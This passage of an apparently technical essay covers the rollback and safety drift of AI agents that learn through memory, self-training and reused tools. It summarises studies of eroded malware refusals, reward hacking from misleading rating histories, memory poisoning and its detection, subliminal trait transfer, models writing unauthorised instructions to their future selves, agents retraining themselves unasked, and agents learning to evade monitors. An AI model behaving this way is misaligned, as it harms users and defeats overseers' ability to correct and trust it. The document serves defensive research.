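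When the earlier state can't be restored, a second action can sometimes *compensate* for the first. *Task-State Governance* (2026) gives the example of a cancellation message sent after a mistaken notification. Before a rollback, its design also shows the user which effects the system can't reverse. *POLAR* (2026) describes an existing system, SagaLLM, that prepares a compensating action for each step in advance and runs these actions in reverse order if a task fails.

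Such systems mostly handle a failure within one task, whereas a bad snapshot may affect thousands of finished tasks. If an agent does a million tasks a day and a faulty version takes a harmful action in 0.1% of them, there will be 2,000 harmful actions to find after 48 hours. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, recommends linking every outside effect to the records that justified it, so that someone who discovers a bad record can list what followed from it. Only 27 of the 435 works in the survey offered any rollback mechanism.

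### Output that trains the next version

A withdrawn snapshot also leaves behind conversations, code and saved memories, which may become training data. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* warns that goals and values could spread between copies of a model through shared memory or online learning.

OpenAI had a harmless case of contaminated training data. After it launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, the word "goblin" became 175% more common in ChatGPT's responses. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), one cause was that a reward used to train an optional "Nerdy" personality tended to be higher for responses that mentioned such creatures. That personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". The habit then spread to responses that didn't use the personality, and OpenAI found many examples of it in the data used to train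 GPT-5.5.

OpenAI removed the reward and filtered out training data that contained the words. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, so restoring an older model would not have fixed it. GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins even more than GPT-5.4 had, and OpenAI had to add an instruction to its coding agent to suppress the mentions.

Some traits may leave no trace that engineers can search for, as they can for the word "goblin". In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues took a model that preferred owls, had it write sequences of numbers, and trained a second model on them. The second model came to prefer owls too. The peer-reviewed version, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, reports the same for broadly misaligned behaviour. The effect appeared only when both models came from the same base model, which is normally true of successive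 snapshots.

The effect may be fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a small open model on numbers generated by a copy that favored wolves. With the same standing instructions as in training, the model named wolves 50.4% of the time, up from 8.9%, but it did so only 12.9% of the time without those instructions. The effect disappeared when they trained all the model's weights instead of a small set of added ones. However, Cloud and colleagues found it reliably in larger OpenAI models, whose fine-tuning method is not public.

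Given this uncertainty, a developer should exclude a bad version's output by its source as well as its content. This requires labeling every stored conversation with the model snapshot that produced it. The labels add almost no overhead, and filtering by them works even if nobody knows what the hidden signal looks like.

### Why learned patterns are hard to remove

Restoring a clean snapshot also discards everything useful the model has learned since. Removing only the bad part is difficult because each training step depends on the weights that earlier steps produced.

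Subtracting a bad example's update from a model does not undo its effect on later updates. A simple model might have one weight, which starts at 0 and moves halfway towards a target with each training example. A bad example with a target of 10 moves the weight to 5, and a good example with a target of 2 then moves it to 3.5. Subtracting the bad step of 5 gives −1.5, but a model that had seen only the good example would be at 1. The effect is harder to remove from a real model, where billions of weights interact over thousands of steps and the same weights support many behaviours.

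Instead of rolling back, developers can train the model not to show the unwanted behaviour. This may only suppress it, and Abdullah X cites research in which further training quickly restored behaviour that a model had apparently forgotten. Tests can't confirm that the behaviour is gone, because they cover only some of the requests that might trigger it. Developers who restore an earlier snapshot don't have to search for the behaviour, as long as the snapshot really predates the fault.

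### Preparing for a rollback

*Data lineage* is a record of the data and the earlier snapshot that went into each new model snapshot. Together with labels on the model's output, it lets a developer find every later version that a fault could have reached. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative similarly proposes mandatory logs of what a model learns during deployment. Of the available preparations, lineage probably gives the most benefit for the effort, since dating the fault, excluding data and replaying the rest all depend on it. But it covers only the developer's own systems. If a user publishes code that an agent wrote and the developer later collects it from the web, the label is gone.

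Outsiders have much less information. *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served* examined the public documentation of 13 providers and found that none fully connected the version in a safety evaluation to the version in service. A customer who notices a change may be unable to tell which update caused it.

Developers can also store new learning separately from the original weights. In *low-rank adaptation* (LoRA), a common method, training leaves a weight matrix W₀ unchanged and learns two thin matrices, B and A:

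W = W₀ + (α/r)BA.

Here r is the *rank*, which sets how thin the matrices are, and α controls the size of the change. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 8, this *adapter* has about 65,000 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in the full matrix, so a developer could store every version. Removing the adapter restores the original weights exactly.

*CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that learns this way during use. In a test of whether it followed its rules under pressure from hostile users, its success rate rose from 27.2% to 75.2%. Giving the model past examples to read, without changing any weights, resulted in a rate of 24.1%. So an adapter can hold a lot of useful learning, at least on this narrow task.

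Adapters make a rollback easier, but removing one discards everything it learned, good and bad. A developer could train a new adapter each month, but March's would have learned to work on top of February's, so removing only February's would cause the same problem as subtracting one training step. The agent in *CLaaS* also keeps each experience for up to 50 updates, so its developer would have to delete the bad records as well as restore the adapter. Adapters also don't make contaminated data safe to train on. In experiments by Nief and colleagues, adapters were where hidden traits spread.

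The best way to prepare for rolling back an agent's actions is to choose reversible ones where possible. An agent can save a copy before editing a file, propose code on a separate branch, or leave an email as a draft. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes requiring explicit permission for any action that the system can't compensate for. It also finds that current production systems fall furthest short of its design in rollback.

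Asking permission takes up people's time. Waghmare and Sufi replayed recorded agent runs with a guard that asks for approval before hard-to-reverse actions and, once the agent has read any data, before sending data to unapproved destinations. The guard would have stopped for approval at the harmful action in all 29 attacks they could trace, while a simpler rule that separates reading from writing would have done so in 18. In harmless runs, the guard asked about 1.6 times per run, almost the same as the simpler rule. At that rate, an agent that does a million tasks a day would ask about 1.6 million questions a day, and people would soon approve them without reading them.

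Some requests can be undone only for a limited time. *NaSh* (2025) proposes that online services return the conditions for undoing each request, including any deadline. A developer could compare those deadlines with how long it usually takes to find a fault. If a service allows cancellation for 24 hours and faults usually take 48 hours to find, most of a bad snapshot's requests can no longer be cancelled when the fault is found. The developer could then hold the riskiest requests from each new snapshot for longer, or ask a person to approve them.

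## Agents that change between releases through memory or self-training

A release gate can only test changes that arrive as releases. Cursor has a release every few hours, but an agent that saves notes can change after every task without one. Each agent also builds up its own history. If a company runs 10,000 agents with the same weights and each saves five notes a day, that makes 50,000 new versions a day, and running 500 test tasks on each would take 25 million runs a day. Testing one agent and approving the rest would take far fewer runs, but it would reveal little about agents with different notes.

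The keynote talk *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025) points out that many evaluation and alignment techniques assume a single model that stays the same. Evaluation results can become outdated as a model learns, and an agent's memory may change much faster than its weights.

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested four ways that agents change themselves and found that safety got worse in all four. The agents trained their weights, saved memories, built tools, or rearranged their workflow (the sequence of model calls that handles a task).

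### Training on self-made exercises

In self-training, a model learns from data it has generated. Shao and colleagues mainly studied a method called Absolute-Zero, in which one model writes coding problems, solves them and is rewarded when a program confirms its answers are correct. They gave harmful requests, including the 400 in a test called HarmBench, to published models from before and after this training. Every model gave fewer safe responses after the training.

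To track the loss of safety, the researchers ran the training themselves for 200 steps on two models with 7 billion weights each, repeating HarmBench every 10 steps. Safety declined gradually, so a gate that compared each snapshot with the one before could easily have passed them all. A gate that tested only ability would have approved the result. In the published models, training raised one 7-billion-weight model's score from 64.8% to 74.4% on a maths test and from 17.5% to 25.3% on a coding test.

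The exercises contained nothing harmful, so filtering them for dangerous content would not have helped. The researchers also collected the correct solutions and trained a fresh copy of one model to imitate them, without reinforcement learning. That copy gave safe responses to 52.25% of requests, compared with 63.5% for the model trained with reinforcement learning. Shao and colleagues suspect that the pressure to improve at the task is a main cause of the loss of safety. The comparison is too simple to establish that, but it shows that the loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning.

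Several of these were base models, which developers have not yet trained to act as assistants, so safety may fall by a different amount in a finished product. However, safety also fell in a 70-billion-parameter assistant model that had trained on planning tasks it generated itself. An agent that operates a computer became less cautious after self-training. It had refused harmful instructions and avoided phishing websites, but afterwards it followed the instructions and clicked on the sites. Its success rate on tasks in a code editor rose from 13.0% to 40.5%.

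People set up the training in these experiments, but Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* (September 2026) reports that agents assigned routine maintenance sometimes chose to retrain the model they ran on, although nobody had told them to.

### Harmless notes that weaken refusals

Memory can have a similar effect without any change to the weights. Shao and colleagues gave a coding agent, built on the 480-billion-parameter Qwen3-Coder, three rounds of practice on 50 ordinary software problems. The agent summarised what had worked as a set of strategies. The researchers then gave the model these strategies and tested it on 160 requests to write malware from the RedCode-Gen test.

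| | Without memory | With memory |
|---|---|---|
| Requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% |
| Successful attacks | 0.6% | 20.6% |
| Software problems solved | 46.0% | 60.0% |

The agent refused 159 of the 160 requests at first and 87 afterwards, and successful attacks rose from 1 to 33. The other 40 responses in the later test were neither refusals nor successful attacks under the test's criteria.

The comparison is flawed because the instructions changed along with the memory. The basic instructions described the model only as a helpful coding assistant, but the version used with memory also encouraged it to use strategies from earlier successes to complete the current task. That encouragement alone may have weakened refusals. A third test, with the same encouragement and an empty or irrelevant memory, would have separated the two effects. The combined effect still matters, though, because many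 real agents receive instructions of this kind.

### Learning from customers' ratings

A second experiment examined what agents learn from past ratings. The researchers wrote 40 cases, ten each in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. In each case, the agent saw three successful and three failed past interactions, and how often each action had earned a high rating, then answered a new request. In one medical case, the history favoured reassurance over sending people to hospital. Gemini 2.5 Pro reassured a user who had been shot and suggested deep breathing.

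Shao and colleagues call this *deployment-time reward hacking*. It resembles the way Composer learned to avoid risky edits, except that the agent's weights stay the same and the shortcut comes from its memory. The paper gives the following counts of unsafe responses for one of its three runs:

| Model | Sales | Service | Medicine | Finance | Total of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0 | 8 | 6 | 0 | 14 |
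| Claude Sonnet 4 | 7 | 10 | 6 | 0 | 23 |
| GPT-4o | 9 | 8 | 6 | 1 | 24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 | 9 | 6 | 4 | 29 |
| Qwen3-235B | 10 | 10 | 6 | 4 | 30 |
| GPT-4.1 | 10 | 8 | 10 | 4 | 32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 | 10 | 10 | 9 | 39 |

Without memory, none of the seven models gave an unsafe response. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged the responses and was also one of the models tested, but human judges disagreed with it on at most two of the 40 cases for any model.

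The models did worst in customer service, where an undeserved refund costs the company money but doesn't look dangerous. They were less influenced by a bad history when the request was plainly criminal, such as asking when to invest money stolen from a grandmother. Safety training therefore seems to protect best against harms that are easy to recognise.

The researchers wrote the histories to make a bad action look successful, and the customer service instructions defined success as a satisfaction score of at least 90. The experiment shows that seven capable models from 2025 or earlier would follow a misleading record. Because it can't show how often such records form, these percentages don't estimate how often deployed agents go wrong.

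In a smaller simulation, a service agent built up its own record over 100 rounds with simulated customers. Every 10 rounds, the researchers gave it 10 test requests. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it suddenly got much worse. The logs showed that between rounds 50 and 60 it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, after which it began to associate refunds with success. A single lucky experience was enough to cause this decline, whereas self-training had eroded safety gradually. The result comes from one simulated history, and the customers were models with artificial standards. For example, one rating prompt in the paper calls for a high score only if a sales agent lies about a product.

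### Tools, workflows and simple fixes

An agent that saves programs it has written can also save their security flaws. Shao and colleagues gave eight models 25 pairs of tasks. For example, the first task might be to unpack an ordinary archive, for which the agent could write a reusable tool. The second might be to unpack an archive with a malicious file path, which could make an unsafe tool overwrite a system file. On average, the agents handled 65.5% of the second tasks unsafely. In about half of those cases, the saved tool was faulty, and in the rest the agent used a sound tool without the necessary checks. An agent that wrote new code each time might make the same mistakes, so the 65.5% doesn't show how much harm comes from reuse.

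The models were even worse at judging other people's code. The researchers hid malicious instructions in copies of eight popular projects, producing 371 samples, and asked six models to turn the samples into tools. The highest refusal rate for any model was only 7.28%.

An automatic search for a better coding workflow produced one that generates three answers and selects one of them. Accuracy on an ordinary coding test rose from 81.6% to 93.3%, but the refusal rate for malware requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. The selection step tended to pick more detailed answers, and working malware is more detailed than a harmless imitation.

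The researchers tried a simple fix for most of these problems:

| What had changed | Fix | Measure | Without fix | With fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Further training on 1,000 safety examples | Safe responses | 59.5% | 62.75% |
| Stored strategies | Tell the agent that memories are for reference only | Refusals | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Record of ratings | The same instruction | Unsafe responses | 71.8% | 51.4% |
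| Tools from outside | Tell the agent to check the code's safety first | Refusals (Qwen3-235B) | 7.28% | 69.0% |
| Workflow | Add a safety warning to the selection step | Refusals | 5.6% | 13.1% |

The instruction about stored strategies is worth using because it did not reduce the agent's success rate on software problems, which stayed at 60%. However, it recovered only about a quarter of the lost refusals. Someone also has to find each problem before adding a fix for it, and the new workflow had looked harmless until the researchers tested it with malware requests.

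### How summaries distort a memory

An agent's memory can become wrong even if its original notes were accurate. Agents condense their notes to save space, and some later condense the summaries. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (Lam, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who likes mildly spicy food. One summary leaves out "mild", a later one changes "likes" to "loves", and the agent ends up recommending wings made with extremely hot ghost peppers. Each version differs only slightly from the one before, so a check that compared only consecutive versions could pass them all.

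Lam and colleagues call this *semantic drift* and propose measuring it as

δ = 1 − sim(E(M), E(K)),

where M is the current memory and K is the truth it should represent. In practice, K could be an unedited log of what the agent originally observed. E turns a text into an *embedding*, a long list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings usually get similar lists. The function sim is the cosine of the angle between the two lists. If they point in the same direction, δ is 0, and if they are at right angles, it is 1.

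The measure is easy to compute, but it can miss small changes that matter. "Deploy on Fridays" and "never deploy on Fridays" share most of their words and may have similar embeddings. If the agent embeds a store of 200 notes as a whole, one altered note will hardly change the result, so it would be better to compare each note with the log entries it is based on. A good summary also leaves out trivial details, which raises δ harmlessly.

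An agent can also learn bad behaviour from an accurate record. The service agent did receive a high rating for its unreasonable refund, so a note of that event would match the log almost perfectly. δ would stay near zero while the agent's behaviour got worse.

Lam and colleagues propose keeping two records to limit distortion, a working memory the agent can edit and a log it can only add to. Every N updates, the system would correct the working memory against the log. They argue that if each update adds an error of at most ε, the total after T updates can reach Tε without these corrections but only about Nε with them. The Nε limit assumes that each correction leaves little error, which is hard to guarantee when a language model does the correcting.

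The proof also adds up the errors from each step, but cosine distance can grow faster than their sum. Suppose each rewrite turns the embedding one degree further from the original. The first rewrite gives a δ of 0.00015. Thirty times that is about 0.005, but δ after 30 rewrites is actually 1 − cos 30°, or about 0.13. Correcting the memory every five rewrites would keep δ below 0.004, so frequent corrections are still a good idea.

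The design also checks each new note before saving it and rejects notes that contradict a protected set of core facts. This would stop a note that gives the wrong refund deadline. It probably wouldn't stop a note saying "customers rate refunds highly", because that contradicts none of the core facts. A strict check can also reject accurate new information, such as a user's change of address, and every check adds a delay.

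The design also hides notes that the agent hasn't used for a long time. A note's weight after t days without use is

w = exp(−(t/η)^κ),

where η sets how quickly notes fade and κ sets the shape of the decline. With η at 30 days and κ at 1, a note unused for 90 days has a weight of 0.05. That suits last month's meeting times. But a warning never to restart the payroll server on payday might matter only once a month, and a year-end instruction would be almost gone by the time the agent needed it. Important rules would have to be exempt. Lam and colleagues present a design and some hypotheses to test, without experiments, so nobody yet knows how well these parts work together.

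### Finding the memory responsible

*DriftGuard* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that tries to predict how a note will change an agent's behaviour, which checking the note's content doesn't reveal. The paper uses "memory drift" to mean a change in behaviour caused by a planted or misleading memory, rather than gradual distortion.

In one example, an agent retrieves five memories before booking a flight. One that looks routine contains an attacker's payment address, and the agent sends the user's details there. A filter that looks for odd wording would instead pick another memory, which looks suspicious but is harmless. The reliable way to find the harmful memory is to rewrite one memory at a time, removing anything harmful, and rerun the rest of the task each time.

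Pan and colleagues do this in advance to create training data. For each memory, they compare the original run with one in which a language model has neutralised that memory, and record whether neutralising it

- changes the agent's next action
- prevents a successful attack
- prevents a violation of the rules
- lets the agent complete a task it would otherwise have failed.

They repeat each comparison three times and take the majority result. They then train a 7-billion-parameter model to predict the four answers from what is known before the agent acts. In use, the highest of the four predicted probabilities is the memory's risk score. If the score reaches a set threshold, GPT-5.6 Sol rewrites the memory before the agent receives it.

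Pan and colleagues tested detection on three collections of poisoned memories. The table shows the results for an agent based on GPT-5.6 Luna, with each detector set to wrongly flag 10% of harmless memories. Claude Opus 5, the best of the general models they tried as detectors, serves as the comparison.

| Test | Share of memories that cause drift | Caught by DriftGuard | Caught by Claude Opus 5 |
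|---|---|---|---|
| MINJA | 6.4% | 66.8% | 53.2% |
| AgentPoison | 10.6% | 72.6% | 56.2% |
| MPBench | 4.1% | 55.2% | 39.8% |

DriftGuard was clearly better, but only about one in five of its alarms would be right. Of 1,000 memories like those in MPBench, about 41 cause drift. DriftGuard would flag 23 of these, along with 96 harmless ones. Deleting every flagged memory would therefore do a lot of damage, which is a good reason to rewrite them instead.

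DriftGuard defended agents much better than these figures might suggest. Across three other benchmarks and three kinds of attack, 20% to 77% of attacks succeeded against undefended agents, compared with 3% to 6% against agents using DriftGuard. In the hardest case, where planted memories have no effect until a sensitive topic comes up, the success rate fell from 77.4% to 3.3%. The agent also completed 56.1% of its tasks, up from 11.5%. DriftGuard added about 1.5 seconds per task, compared with 6.2 seconds for the fastest alternative.

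The researchers set the threshold separately for each benchmark, using similar data, so a new kind of attack might evade the method more often. The method also changes only one memory at a time. If two notes both contain the attacker's payment address, neutralising either one alone may not change what the agent does, and the training data will label both as harmless. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that they don't capture such combinations. The method would probably have the same weakness with the coding agent that lost its refusals, since many harmless strategies may each have contributed a little.

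### Safeguards for a memory store

Industrial teams record where their data came from, test new versions before deploying them, and keep old ones in case they need to restore them. Shao and colleagues recommend much the same for agents that change themselves: a permanent log of every change, saved versions with the safe ones marked, a tested way to restore them, and automatic safety tests before a change takes effect. They did not test these recommendations, but we can work out roughly what each would require and where it would fail.

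**Logged and sourced writes.** For each note, the log would record the time, the model snapshot, the task, and any user, document or earlier note it came from. If a web page turned out to be malicious, the developer could then find every note based on it. But the source is a poor guide to whether a note is safe. The lesson about refunds, for example, came from a genuine customer rating. Notes that an agent wrote itself also need checking. *OpenAI's models wrote instructions to their future selves* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that OpenAI caught some models in training putting unauthorised instructions into the summaries they would later continue from.

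Tracing also gets harder as notes build on each other. An agent may have 20 old notes in view when it writes a new one, and no one can tell from the log which of them influenced it. After a few rounds, almost every note may be linked to the bad one.

New notes could stay in a waiting area, inactive, until the agent has passed a set of tests with them. Reading the notes would not be enough, because the strategies that weakened refusals came from ordinary bug fixes. If an agent saves 20 notes a day and the test has 50 tasks, testing each note separately would take 1,000 runs a day. Testing the day's notes together takes only 50, and if they fail, the developer can find a single harmful note in about five rounds by repeatedly halving the set. As with DriftGuard, this can miss notes that do harm only in combination.

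Waiting also makes the agent slower to learn. If a user says "stop emailing my clients", the agent should obey at once. A sensible rule might let notes that restrict the agent take effect immediately and delay those that give it more freedom or change how it works in general.

**Copies to restore.** A store of 200 notes of 100 words each takes up about 120 kilobytes, so a year of daily copies needs only about 44 megabytes. Restoring last week's copy loses a week of good notes, but a developer can often delete one bad note and keep the rest. If the agent has since written "offer refunds before customers ask" on the basis of the bad note, the developer has to delete that too. Weights are harder to repair this way because later updates depend on earlier ones in ways that nobody can easily separate. Restoring the notes doesn't change the agent's saved tools and workflow, so the developer also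 has to check those.

**Fixed probe tasks.** The developer could regularly give every agent the same test requests. It should run them on a temporary copy of each agent, so that the original doesn't save notes about the test. Running them on the same model with an empty memory shows how much of any difference in results comes from the agent's saved notes.

A test of ten malware requests is enough to catch a collapse, since an agent that refuses only 54.4% of such requests has about a 1 in 440 chance of refusing all ten. The test is much worse at detecting erosion, because an agent that refuses 95% would still pass 60% of the time. Testing all 10,000 agents in the earlier example every day with 50 tasks each would take 500,000 runs a day. Testing 500 of them a day would take 25,000, but each agent would then wait 20 days between tests, and a sudden change like the one at round 60 would go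 unnoticed for ten days on average. It would be better to start with the agents whose notes have changed a lot.

**Alarms across groups.** A company can compare agents that do similar work. If most service agents refund about 4% of orders and one refunds 12%, somebody should read the notes in its memory. With 10,000 agents checked daily and normally distributed refund rates, an alarm set at three standard deviations would go off by chance for about 27 agents a day. The company would therefore need a stricter limit or a second test. Some agents will also have a good reason for an unusual rate, such as a faulty product. If the agents share a memory store, they may all start giving more refunds at once, and none will stand out. The company would then need a holdout group of agents that use an older copy of the store.

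Some products already provide parts of this. AWS's *AGENTREL05-BP02 Facilitate reliable adaptation through evaluation-driven improvement cycles* describes Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Evaluations, a service that regularly tests agents on representative tasks, compares the results with examples of good behaviour and flags declines. A companion service can raise an alarm if feedback collection fails. Anthropic's feature for cleaning up memory stores keeps the original so that it can be restored. The product descriptions give no figures on how many bad changes these features catch.

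AWS also advises against letting agents change their own behaviour while they run, because noisy feedback can make them worse and a bad automatic update may reach all of a company's agents. It recommends collecting feedback during use, testing changes to instructions and settings offline, and introducing them gradually. Changes then arrive as releases, which the release gate can test. However, an agent may repeat a mistake until the next release. A developer could reduce this problem by letting agents save facts about a user immediately, such as a new address, while holding changes to general strategies for the next release.

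### Are text memories safer than weights?

People and monitoring programs can read, search and delete text memories. A developer can also delete them all and return to the model that evaluators tested, provided its weights have not changed. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, part of a series that Subramani introduces in *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents*, considers the risks of continual learning much more severe when updates are hard to interpret and can take a model arbitrarily far from its tested version. It notes that when memories are text, a filter can examine what an agent has kept as well as what it was shown.

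The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests a related architecture that separates stable parts, which hold the safety behaviour, from parts that learn. Fixed weights with an editable memory might be a simple version of this. Such a separation preserves the original safety training but doesn't guarantee that the agent will act on it. The coding agent refused far fewer requests with its notes, even though its weights never changed. Someone who reads every note may still not foresee their combined effect. The stronger argument for storing memory as text is that a developer can undo the damage by deleting the notes.

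During ordinary training, a developer chooses the data and can remove tasks that reward bad behaviour. An agent that learns at work, by either method, learns from whatever its job rewards, which may include bad behaviour. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* compares this to people who become less honest about their time when they are paid by the hour. It also mentions an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to help a simulated student with homework while avoiding obvious signs of AI. Such a job can teach an agent to conceal things even if nobody intends any harm.

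The essay also predicts that agents will reflect on their goals, for instance when two instructions conflict. A learning agent can save its conclusions and build on them, whereas an ordinary chatbot loses them when the session ends. Other researchers consulted for the essay disagree about how likely agents are to question their broader goals. If they do, written notes would at least give a monitor a chance to notice.

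Shared memory makes any fault more serious. Suppose each agent does 100 tasks a day and a bad note goes unnoticed for two days. The note can affect 200 tasks if it is in one agent's private store, and 200,000 if 1,000 agents share the store. The essay adds that values which favour gaining influence are especially likely to spread, because an agent that holds them has a reason to pass them on. Text memories make this easier, since an agent can copy a file of notes much more easily than it can steal a model's weights. The essay still considers opaque shared memories the greater danger.

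Audits also become harder, even when the notes are readable. Before release, evaluators can generate a large artificial memory, but they would have difficulty imitating months of real work in which one event led to another. After release, they could test copies of real memory stores, but this would be expensive, and the stores may contain private information. An agent might also learn things its developer deliberately left out of its training data. A malicious user could supply them one piece at a time, which is harder for a filter to catch than a complete set of training examples.

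Developers often have a second, trusted model monitor an agent's actions. If the agent can see the monitor's verdicts and learn from them, it is in effect practising how to get past the monitor, so the developer has to keep the verdicts out of the agent's memory and training data. The essay suggests that the monitor should have fixed weights and see little of the agent's memory, because updating its weights or reading that memory could make it less trustworthy. But without that memory, the monitor may not understand why an action is suspicious.

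Developers may still choose to update weights because, in the *CLaaS* experiment, training worked far better than giving the agent past examples to read. For agents whose weights are updated, *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* suggests a small amount of training in good character each day before the new weights are deployed. Shao and colleagues tried a single round of similar training after self-training had finished, and recovered only about three percentage points of safety. Daily training might work better because it would start before the losses had built up, but a developer would need to test the agent's refusals each day to find out.
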